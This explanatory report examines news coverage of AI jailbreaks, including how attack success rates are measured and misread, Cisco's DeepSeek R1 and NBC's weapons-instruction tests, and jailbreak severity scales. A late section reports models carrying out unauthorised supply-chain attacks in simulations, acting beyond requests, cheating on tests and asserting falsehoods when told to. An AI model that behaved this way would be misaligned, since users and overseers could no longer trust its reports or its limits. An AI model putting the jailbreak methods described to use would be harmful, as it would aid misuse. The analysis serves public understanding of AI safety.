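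In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) measured how alarming the coverage is by looking for language about danger, including deception, weapons and crime. The share of AI articles containing it rose from 37.7 per cent before ChatGPT to 44.8 per cent afterwards. However, in one of the main groups of words they counted, only about half of the uses mentioned AI as part of the risky situation.

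Negative coverage of AI may reflect newspapers' general tone more than AI itself. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 others from the same 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, none published after 2024. Language models rated 33.1 per cent of the North American AI articles as negative, more than twice the rate in any other region. But they rated even more of the other North American articles, 40.8 per cent, as negative. North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary message than those from elsewhere, and this gap fell to 5 points once the researchers controlled for negative tone. An analyst who found that jailbreak stories sound hopeless would need to compare them with other articles from the same outlets before attributing that tone to jailbreaks.

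In health news the main worry is accuracy. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, found that 78.9 per cent of 2,254 American news items about language models in health mentioned problems with the quality of information, such as invented facts. This category includes racist answers, but only as one example among several. Fewer than 3 per cent of the items explained how the models generate text. Without that explanation, readers may not see why a company cannot simply delete the dangerous answers, and so may be more inclined to think jailbreaks are easy to fix.

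### How could someone count jailbreak stories?

None of these researchers counted jailbreak stories separately, and nobody else seems to have published a count. Making one would not be especially difficult, but it would require an archive that includes paywalled newspapers. Piper and Pearman used one such archive, the commercial service Factiva.

A random sample of AI news would not work because jailbreaks are too rare. Only 29 of the 1,060 harms that Allaham and colleagues sorted by hand were security risks of any kind. Shen's approach of using two word lists would work better. One list would contain AI terms, and the other would contain words for attacks and safeguards, such as "jailbreak", "guardrails", "bypass" and "prompt injection". Searching for "jailbreak" alone would return stories about prison escapes and unlocked iPhones, and miss stories that mention only bypassed guardrails.

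A language model could then remove the false matches. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents taken from the news, uses a list of more than 100 AI terms for the first pass and a language model for the second. For jailbreak news, the model would also have to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection and from agents that misbehave unprompted, and exclude articles that mention an attack only in passing.

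A useful analysis would record what each article told its readers, including whether the attack produced an insult, a weapon recipe or somebody's private data, and whom the article blamed. It would also record whether the article said how often the attack worked or whether the company had fixed the flaw. Two people should answer these questions by hand for a few hundred articles and publish how well the model matched them on each question, since the model can do well on average but badly in one category.

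The researcher would also need to count attacks and articles separately, since Adversa's report on Grok led to at least five articles about one attack within a week. The researcher would then need a comparison group of articles that discuss safeguards but report no attack. If offensive content were the usual example in both groups, jailbreak news would be an unlikely source of the belief that safety is mainly about offensive content. The case for blaming jailbreak news would be much stronger if offensive content dominated only the jailbreak stories.

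## What do reported attack success rates mean?

An attack success rate is a simple fraction, but it depends on which harmful requests the tester picks, how many times they try each one, whether a person or an AI system judges the answers, and whether an answer must be useful to count as a success. Two honest testers can therefore easily get very different rates for the same model.

The number of attempts probably causes the most confusion. Suppose each attempt to make the school's homework assistant write a whole essay has a 1 per cent chance of working, regardless of whether earlier attempts failed. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so a pupil who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one essay. In general, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success on each attempt.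 The company that sells the assistant can truthfully advertise that it blocks 99 per cent of attempts, while a newspaper can truthfully report that pupils who make 100 attempts succeed 63 per cent of the time.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose instead that the assistant always writes the essay on *Macbeth* and never writes any of the other 99 on the syllabus. If a tester tries every title once, the success rate is again 1 per cent, but a pupil who needs a different essay gains nothing by trying 100 times. Attackers also improve their chances by learning from their failures. Developers suspend accounts, which may stop an attacker long before the hundredth try.

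### Cisco's 100 per cent

On January 31, 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was then dominating technology news. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful behaviours, and used an automated attack program to try to make R1 and several competing models comply with them. The attack succeeded against R1 on all 50 requests.

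Cisco's test of DeepSeek's R1 used 50 harmful requests, and a program searched for a way to get each one answered. Fortune (2025) misread this method, writing that the researchers had "bombarded" R1 with 50 common jailbreak prompts and that it "failed every single test". Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* made a similar mistake in describing 50 separate attacks. Cisco defines its rate as the percentage of behaviours "for which jailbreaks were found", so a request apparently counted as a success no matter how many tries it took, and Cisco didn't report the number of tries. Its 100 per cent is therefore more like the 63 per cent in the homework example than the 1 per cent.

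The other models' results make R1 look much less unusual. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's o1 complied with 26 per cent of the requests and the other models with between 36 and 96 per cent. ITPro lists those others as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. The test had 50 requests, so the model at 96 per cent complied with 48, two fewer than R1.

A sample of 50 requests is too small for that difference to mean anything. If the program's true success rate against R1 were 94 per cent, it would still succeed on every request in about one random sample of 50 out of 20. Cisco wrote that the other models showed "at least partial resistance", a phrase that would cover a model that resisted only two of 50 requests. A commenter on Cisco's post pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better than R1.

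Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged R1's safeguards. The test can't show this, because it compared finished models that differ in many other ways, and one of the conventionally trained models did almost as badly. DeepSeek may instead have put little effort into safeguards.

Another mistake concerns temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Cisco set it to zero so that others could reproduce the results, and called this "the most conservative setting". ITPro wrongly told its readers that this made the models follow their guardrails as strictly as possible.

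The most useful number in Cisco's post may be the assessment's total cost of less than $50, although it makes a poor headline. It gives a rough idea of how little money an attacker would need. It doesn't show what the attacker would get, because Cisco counted "affirmative" answers as successes. Cisco's staff helped check that the jailbreaks were real, but the company reported no test of whether the instructions would work.

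### NBC's 97.2 per cent

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports the results of a test the news organisation ran in October 2025, in which journalists used one known type of jailbreak on several models.

| Model | How people use it | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Free to download | Worked 243 times out of 250 (97.2%) |
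| o4-mini | Older model in ChatGPT | Worked 93% of the time |
| GPT-5-mini | Backup model in ChatGPT | Worked 49% of the time |
| GPT-5 | Main model in ChatGPT | Failed 20 times out of 20 |
| Latest Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok | Other companies' models | Failed on questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons |

The well-known 97.2 per cent figure comes from two models that people mostly use outside ChatGPT, while the main ChatGPT model refused every time. Anyone who downloads the two models can also modify them, and so can often remove their safeguards without a jailbreak.

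NBC's headline was still fair. Free users who sent GPT-5 more than 10 messages in five hours were switched to GPT-5-mini, so an attacker could reach the weaker model just by sending more messages. And 20 refusals are weak evidence that GPT-5 was immune. If the jailbreak worked on 14 per cent of tries, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing 20 refusals in a row.

It is much less clear whether the answers would have helped anybody. For NBC, Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read 10 of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Many of the individual steps looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together. All 10 answers could count as successful attacks without being much use to a terrorist. The 2023 test by Zou and colleagues had the same problem.

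Ten answers from one model can't establish what share of the 243 were useless, and the share probably depends on the subject. NBC also asked about subjects such as defrauding a bank, where a mediocre answer may be good enough.

NBC published these qualifications, but later coverage did not convey them well. Abdullahi (2025) told TechRepublic's readers in *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* that one clever prompt was all it took "to turn a friendly chatbot into a weapons instructor". The headline does not indicate that the main model refused or that an expert doubted the instructions.

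A better test would measure uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do with other tools. NBC describes one that Anthropic commissioned in 2025. Groups of eight to 10 people without relevant scientific experience had two days to plan how to make or acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude Opus 4. Neither group produced a plan that would clearly cause mass casualties, but the group with Claude did somewhat better. Such experiments are slow and expensive, whereas a journalist can send 250 prompts in an afternoon, which is probably why the news reports success rates much more often than uplift.

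### Rates for newer models

Newer models do better on some tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. Gemini's rate for biological weapons was 6.2 per cent.

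If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 tries against Gemini and about 50 against GPT-6.2 Astra, even though all of these rates sound low. The difference between the models may matter more than it seems, because developers can watch for people who ask about nerve agents 50 times.

The 1.4 per cent and Cisco's 26 per cent for o1 come from different tests, so they don't show that OpenAI's safeguards became almost 20 times better. Gray Swan counted single attempts at getting help with chemical weapons, while Cisco's program searched for any route to a much more varied set of answers. OpenAI's safeguards may well have improved, but measuring by how much would require running the same test on both models.

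FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, avoided some of these difficulties by measuring cost. In July 2026 it estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack, under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The testers did not manage to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though others might. A cost estimate already accounts for failed attempts, and most readers can judge whether $300 would deter a criminal.

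A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too many requests, including harmless ones. A chatbot that refused everything would score zero and be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that combines how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, including under attack, with how reliably it answers harmless ones. News reports of jailbreaks rarely mention whether models still answer harmless requests, although Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 jailbreak with a classifier that also blocks more innocent coding requests.

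### The tester's instructions matter too

Red-teamers work from written instructions, and the wording affects what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) begins with a review of 228 earlier exercises and methods. Some gave testers little more than an instruction to make the AI behave badly, while others gave them several hundred words of rules, examples and definitions.

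They then ran an experiment with instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic and Meta. A language model rewrote each set to target harm to people's autonomy, bodies or minds, at three levels of detail. For bodily harm, the vaguest version just named "physical harm" and the most detailed asked for steps for making the poison ricin. An AI attacker followed each of the 45 resulting sets against five downloadable models, and another AI system judged the 20,812 usable answers.

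The same model could look more than twice as easy to attack depending on which instructions a tester used. On GLM-5.2, the attacker succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions named only physical harm in general, but 5.3 per cent when they named a specific physical harm, such as making ricin. Success rates were higher when instructions included worked examples (21.7 per cent, against 14.4 per cent without them) and lower when they defined harm (15.1 per cent, against 18.7 per cent without a definition). Medium-length instructions led to lower success rates than short or long ones.

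The results for length, examples and definitions are less certain than those for the type of harm, because the researchers did not vary these features separately. Only some of the five original exercises contained examples, and those exercises may also have differed from the others in ways that affected the results. No human red-teamers took part. The main patterns did reappear when the researchers used a more powerful model as the attacker and as a target.

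Feffer and colleagues go too far in concluding that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions behind it. When they changed which harm the instructions named, and how precisely, the average rate across the five models only varied between 12.5 and 22.7 per cent. Wording alone could therefore hardly explain the gap between 0 out of 20 for GPT-5 and 243 out of 250 for the downloadable models. They also found that the type of harm named mattered almost as much as the choice of model, but all five models came from two families, Mistral and GLM. Their warning is much more convincing for small differences between rates from different testers.

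### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

None of these rates measures the damage an attack could do. Anthropic and other companies proposed a severity scale in June 2026, after the US government restricted Fable 5, to try to measure that damage for cyberattacks. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) noted that month that people still disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was.

In a fuller draft from early July, Anthropic set out five severity levels: none, low, medium, high and critical. Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors rate a jailbreak "none" if it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools. Otherwise, they score it on four criteria and add up the scores. The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for example, the flaw would take a long time to fix.

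Two invented cases show how the criteria work. In the first, somebody posts a prompt online that makes a chatbot point out an old software flaw that every security scanner already detects. The prompt works every time. In the second, a specialist spends four months finding a way to make a model discover serious, unknown flaws in many kinds of software, which no other available tool can do. The method works one time in 50, and the specialist tells only the developer.

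| Criterion | What raises the score | Old flaw (100% success rate) | New flaws (2% success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Results further beyond existing tools | Zero, so scoring stops | Highest |
| Breadth | More kinds of target or task | – | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Less skill and fewer retries needed | – | Low |
| Discoverability | Technique easier to obtain | – | Zero |
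| Severity | | None | Around the middle, and assessors could raise it |

The attack that fails 98 per cent of the time is serious, unlike the one that always succeeds, which is harmless. If a newspaper printed the serious attack's technique, the danger would grow because the attack's discoverability score would rise from zero to the maximum. NBC avoided doing this by withholding its prompt.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else would have been very valuable to an attacker. Finding it today scores zero because, as SecurityBrief UK explains, scanners and existing models can already do so. This scoring is sensible, but if several companies' models can all do the same dangerous thing once jailbroken, each company can defend itself by pointing to the others and arguing that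 its own jailbreak added nothing.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises other objections to Anthropic's criteria, which are modeled on CVSS, the system security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The US government relied on CVSS scores for years to decide which flaws agencies must fix first, then moved to another method because the scores don't reflect factors such as whether anybody is exploiting a flaw. Anthropic's criteria have a similar gap. A technique would get the same score whether the model answers customers' questions or controls a company's servers.

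Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies whose models are being rated would own the scale. It would prefer that a neutral body own it, such as OWASP, a software security organisation that was already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so also has a stake in the matter, but Anthropic does have a conflict of interest. It would be better if someone other than the developer assigned the scores.

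Industry has kept control of the idea so far. Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS in November 2026.

### Why accuracy matters

If the news helps people tell safe products from unsafe ones, developers have a commercial reason to pay for safety. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) studied this using a game between developers and users in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*. Each developer decides whether to spend extra to make its product safe. Users gain from adopting a safe product and lose more from adopting an unsafe one, but cannot tell which is which. They can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a free news outlet whose verdicts are no better than chance, or pay for one that investigates. Over time, the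 strategies with the highest payoffs spread.

Suppose every user follows the investigative outlet, which is right with probability q. A safe developer then wins each user with probability q, and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. If a user is worth b to the developer and safety costs c, being safe is more profitable only when qb − c > (1 − q)b, or q > ½ + c/(2b). If safety costs half of what a user is worth, the outlet has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. If the outlet is right only half the time, any spending on safety lowers the developer's profit.

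Coverage that treats every chatbot as equally easy to jailbreak gives users who believe it no reason to choose one that resists attacks better. The New York Times did roughly this in 2023 when it left out how well Claude 2 had resisted the attacks.

Good journalism doesn't guarantee safety even in the model. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6 per cent ended with every developer making unsafe products and every user refusing them. In the others, safety tended to rise and fall. Once most products were safe, users stopped paying for news and adopted every product. Unsafe developers took advantage of this, and the news became worth paying for again.

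In the model, products are either safe or unsafe, each user follows at most one outlet, outlets make random errors but have no biases, and no government intervenes. The model also includes only harm to the person using the product. That fits Grok's data leak, which harmed users, but not a jailbreak that elicits weapons information, where the user wants the dangerous answer and other people are harmed.

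Some users even prefer weak safeguards. Under Cisco's post about DeepSeek, one commenter wrote that the lack of filtering "seems like a feature to me", and another concluded that R1 was better because it was less censored. A report of a 100 per cent attack success rate makes R1 more attractive to such readers. The theoretical model therefore gives a reason to expect that accurate news could reward safer developers, but it is not evidence that jailbreak news has done so.

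### What should a news report include?

Above all, reporters should describe what the attack produced and whether it would help someone who already has a search engine. For a weapon recipe, this means asking an expert, as NBC did, and reporting how many answers the expert read. If nobody checked, reporters should say so.

To interpret a success rate, readers need to know how many requests were tested and of what type, how many times each was tried, and how other models did on the same test. Anyone reporting the rate should name the exact model and say how people access it, since a downloadable model and the main version of ChatGPT pose different problems. Readers also need to know whether the flaw still exists, how much skill or money the attack takes, and whether the tester sells a remedy.

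Cisco's result would fit in two sentences: "An automated attack got DeepSeek's R1 to agree to all 50 harmful requests in a sample and another company's leading model to agree to 48. Cisco, which sells protection against such attacks, did not report whether the answers would work."

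## What conclusions do commentators draw from jailbreaks, and do they follow?

A success rate describes how a model did on one test. Some commentators use jailbreaks to argue for much broader claims, such as that the whole field of AI safety has failed or that safeguards exist to enforce good manners. Most of these arguments start from something true but draw conclusions that the facts don't support.

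### Has AI safety failed?

Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, argued in June 2026 that AI safety has failed as a field because years of work have not stopped jailbreaks. He is right that jailbreaks persist. The UK's AI Security Institute works with leading developers to attack their models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, records a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

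Developers don't dispute this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and Anthropic largely agrees. Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of Gray Swan, said in The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) that guardrails would probably remain a challenge for some time.

But Verdon's conclusion only follows if the field was supposed to make jailbreaks impossible. OpenAI's stated aim is to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding one. A locksmith can open almost any front door, yet people still lock theirs, because most burglars aren't locksmiths and few want to spend an hour picking a lock. If safeguards work the same way, they should be judged by how much effort it takes to break them and whether that effort is rising.

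In the best-known measurement, experts at the AI Security Institute took 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a flaw that was already public. On another system, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. The institute describes this as a 40-fold difference and expects a novice would take far longer.

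The 40-fold figure comes from comparing just two systems on one subject, and that subject is among the best defended. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems, and the institute often found it much easier to get around safeguards against other kinds of misuse. The UK government nonetheless announced that the time needed had risen "from minutes to several hours between model generations", which sounds as if it applies to the whole industry.

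The results from 2026 are harder to interpret. The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5. The institute also found such jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. But FAR.AI's automated attacks found none for Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding one that way would cost more than $14,000.

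| System attacked | Attacker | Type of misuse | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading system from 2024–25 | AI Security Institute | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Another, released six months later | AI Security Institute | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | AI Security Institute | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | AI Security Institute, with inside information | Hacking | Often within hours |
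| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | FAR.AI's toolkit | Several, including biological and hacking | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI's toolkit | Several, including biological and hacking | $58, or $24 for hacking alone |

The two results for GPT-5.6 are compatible. FAR.AI's toolkit recombines known techniques, as a low-effort attacker might. The institute's experts can invent new ones, and OpenAI also gave them information that real attackers would not have: the exact wording of its policies, the written reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and instant feedback on how its classifiers labelled each attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore seems hard for an amateur to break but fairly easy for a well-informed expert.

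The institute's tests don't show that the effort needed to jailbreak models for hacking has risen, although the experts' inside information could be masking an increase. OpenAI reports more encouraging results for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose the tests, and they measure only the model's own refusals, which are just one of its defences.

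Imperfect safeguards can be a bigger obstacle than they seem, because a serious cyberattack takes many steps. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model to get meaningful help. Suppose an attack takes 50 exchanges, each has a 90 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, and OpenAI suspends the account at the first block. The attacker's chance of finishing is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. But if the attacker can retry after each block, the safeguards only lengthen the attack from 50 exchanges to about 56 on average.

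This is why OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse at every step, than about those that work on a single task. Some of the universal jailbreaks that the AI Security Institute found kept working on GPT-5.6 throughout long hacking tasks.

Seven hours of expert work would not deter an intelligence service or a well-organised criminal gang. They could also skip the jailbreak and strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, which its developer cannot patch. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that, across 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading downloadable model gave a prohibited answer 44 per cent of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

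Downloadable models are only slightly less capable than closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent downloadable models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on the best models therefore mainly give defenders time, which software companies can use to fix flaws in their products. The institute calls the period between when defenders learn what AI can do and when criminals can do it cheaply an "adaptation buffer".

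Verdon is right that the field has not stopped determined experts. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in December 2025, that "we're a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

Jailbreaks don't show that work on safeguards achieves nothing. FAR.AI traced every weakness it found to a known type of attack, for which other developers already use defences. The AI Security Institute found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, and it thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. One leading model costs $58 to break and another more than $14,000, a difference that would be hard to explain if that effort were futile.

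### Do jailbreaks matter if the information is available elsewhere?

Other commentators think jailbreaks hardly matter, because an attacker could get the same help without one. The security firm Blue41 says roughly this about their real-world impact. The most careful argument in this direction is *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology.

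One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is the phishing email, which tries to get somebody to open a malicious link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline at work. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the chatbot never sees, so a chatbot could only refuse to write phishing emails by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would need to ask is ordinary biology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this information is already online, and that the hard parts are getting materials, working safely in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen.

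Some commentators conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attacks arrive. Email scanners, for example, catch phishing messages whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. These commentators also want developers and governments to judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

This claim is weaker than saying that jailbreaks are trivial. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't consider red-teaming useless, and they make an exception for material that is harmful regardless of how it's used, such as sexual images of children. They also thought that openly released models substantially increased the risk of someone making intimate images of others without consent. Most of their examples need no jailbreak, since a chatbot will write anyone an email about a deadline. If they are right, jailbreak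 stories exaggerate how much safeguards can prevent, but not necessarily the danger.

Marginal risk also changes as models improve. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that the ability of openly released models to find software flaws automatically added little cybersecurity risk. The Star reports that in April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos to only a few organisations because it found such flaws so quickly. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a human directing each step. A jailbreak that unlocked this ability would give an attacker a capability that search engines don't provide.

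Even experts might benefit. Anthropic thinks its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", who presumably need the least help. But developers have an interest in making their models sound powerful, so independent tests are more convincing.

The AI Security Institute ran a study in which people without a scientific background had to write a plan for a laboratory procedure with viruses. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times higher for those who used leading AI models than for those who had only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, those odds would mean that about 54 per cent of the AI group had, which is 2.7 times the share, not 4.7 times.

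Both groups could look up the same facts, so information can be available elsewhere without being as easy to use. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, but the institute also found that the best models were up to 90 per cent better than human experts at helping people whose laboratory experiments had gone wrong. Such practical advice addresses one of the difficulties that Narayanan and Kapoor thought would hold attackers back. The institute's published figures don't show how much it would help somebody complete a real attack.

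Their argument about context has held up better. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same work as finding one to exploit it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-5.6*, "You either can write secure code, or you cannot." OpenAI now tries to supply the missing context from outside the model. It reviews accounts with a pattern of suspicious requests and lets security researchers do more once it has verified their identity.

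*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to the essay, is consistent with this. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Jailbreaks still matter when safety measures are divided this way, because the best ones get past both kinds. The institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, for example, defeated OpenAI's classifiers as well as the model's training.

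### Are safeguards mostly about manners and politics?

This was reasonable to believe in early 2023, when DAN and CNBC's violent haiku were in the news. The dispute over "woke AI" added the complaint that chatbots were politically slanted, which Allaham and colleagues found in right-wing outlets. People who think safeguards are a way to impose political views will probably see a jailbreak as closer to free speech than to an attack.

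Companies still restrict offensive content. The first safety tests listed in OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 cover categories such as hate, harassment, sexual content and gore. OpenAI estimates that about nine in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break its harassment policy. Someone has to decide what counts as hateful, and people with different politics will disagree about it.

But the strictest safeguards cover subjects like cybersecurity and biological or chemical danger. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about those two subjects, and a second AI system then examines them and blocks the high-risk answers. A request for a rude poem would not trigger either stage. Anthropic intends its cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 to block help with activities such as ransomware, sabotage of power and water systems, and data theft. Anthropic does not try to stop people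 from extracting its models' hidden instructions, as Kevin Liu did with Bing in 2023, and even publishes them.

OpenAI set similar priorities in its testing. The company spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, and judged them by how many hacking tasks they let an attacker complete, not by how polite the model's answers were. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83 per cent of the tasks under the best jailbreak, almost exactly its normal score. With blocking on, it completed 10 per cent, and none after OpenAI had adapted its defences to that attack. The zero is less impressive than it sounds, since the next attack will be different.

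Political bias is a separate problem from malicious use, and Anthropic tests for the two in different parts of its evaluations. A developer could drop every rule about political speech and keep its defences against malware, and a critic of "woke AI" could consistently want both. Some content rules, such as those against sexual images of children, aren't a matter of manners anyway.

Demonstrations that produce offensive text also reveal little about a model's other safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that safeguards against biological misuse were often much stronger than the rest, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A journalist who gets a chatbot to write a slur has therefore probably tested one of the weaker safeguards. Davies likewise distinguishes universal jailbreaks from one-off toxic remarks.

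### Does resistance to jailbreaks show that a model is aligned?

Withstanding every attack in a jailbreak test doesn't show that a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developers and users intend. The tester plays a hostile user and checks whether the model refuses, but a misaligned model can cause harm when nobody is attacking it. The homework assistant that secretly changes the marks might still refuse every pupil who asks for a finished essay.

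A system's resistance to jailbreaks may come from a separate safety classifier rather than from the model. The classifier would block the same request whatever the model's goals were.

GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak scores would have wrongly predicted its behaviour in simulations by the AI Security Institute. OpenAI found Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the simulations it carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Such attacks tamper with software or services that other people rely on. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists this separately from its resistance to jailbreaks. That assessment and the Institute's finding could both be correct, since the simulations tested only one kind of misbehaviour.

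GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, but OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things users had not asked for, though this was still rare. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, caught Sol cheating so often on a test of software skills that it considered the score unreliable. OpenAI attributes much of this to the model's greater persistence. The evidence is mixed, since Sol tried to cheat in 12 per cent of attempts in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-5.5.

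Strict obedience to a developer's instructions wouldn't make a model safe either. An obedient model could resist every jailbreak and still lie to its users if the developer told it to. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false.

A successful jailbreak also isn't evidence that the model has aims of its own. A model that writes a forbidden essay for a persistent student is doing what its user asked.

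Safeguards against misuse can still limit the damage from a misaligned model, because a classifier can block a dangerous command whether a criminal asked for it or the model came up with it unprompted. Wijk and colleagues thought such safeguards would probably have limited the damage at Hugging Face.

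## Do news stories about AI failures change people's minds?

Readers may not draw the same conclusions from jailbreaks as commentators do. The best way to find out what readers conclude would be to randomly assign people to see either jailbreak stories or something else, then compare the two groups' beliefs. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Existing experiments used other kinds of AI news or short persuasive messages, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreak stories.

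*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) comes closest to a direct test. It had 92 people try to jailbreak chatbots and then write down their thoughts. Of these, 33 were astonished that a seemingly secure model could be manipulated, and eight reported trusting it less. A majority, 53, thought that stronger security measures and regulation were urgent. Few people who believed safety was hopeless or trivial would have written that. But the study had no comparison group, and breaking a safeguard yourself is more vivid than reading that somebody else did. The other 39 participants may also have favoured regulation without mentioning it.

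In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), some AI experts received a Wired article about a new way to block malicious use of AI. It served only as a dull baseline to compare with passages about AI catastrophe.

### Does one AI risk crowd out another?

Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. If they are right, jailbreak stories about rude chatbots might also make readers worry less about weapons. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this argument in three online experiments during 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

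Each experiment randomly divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

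Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the third experiment asked about all three. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings.

| Belief | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential catastrophes | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
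| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | −0.42 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

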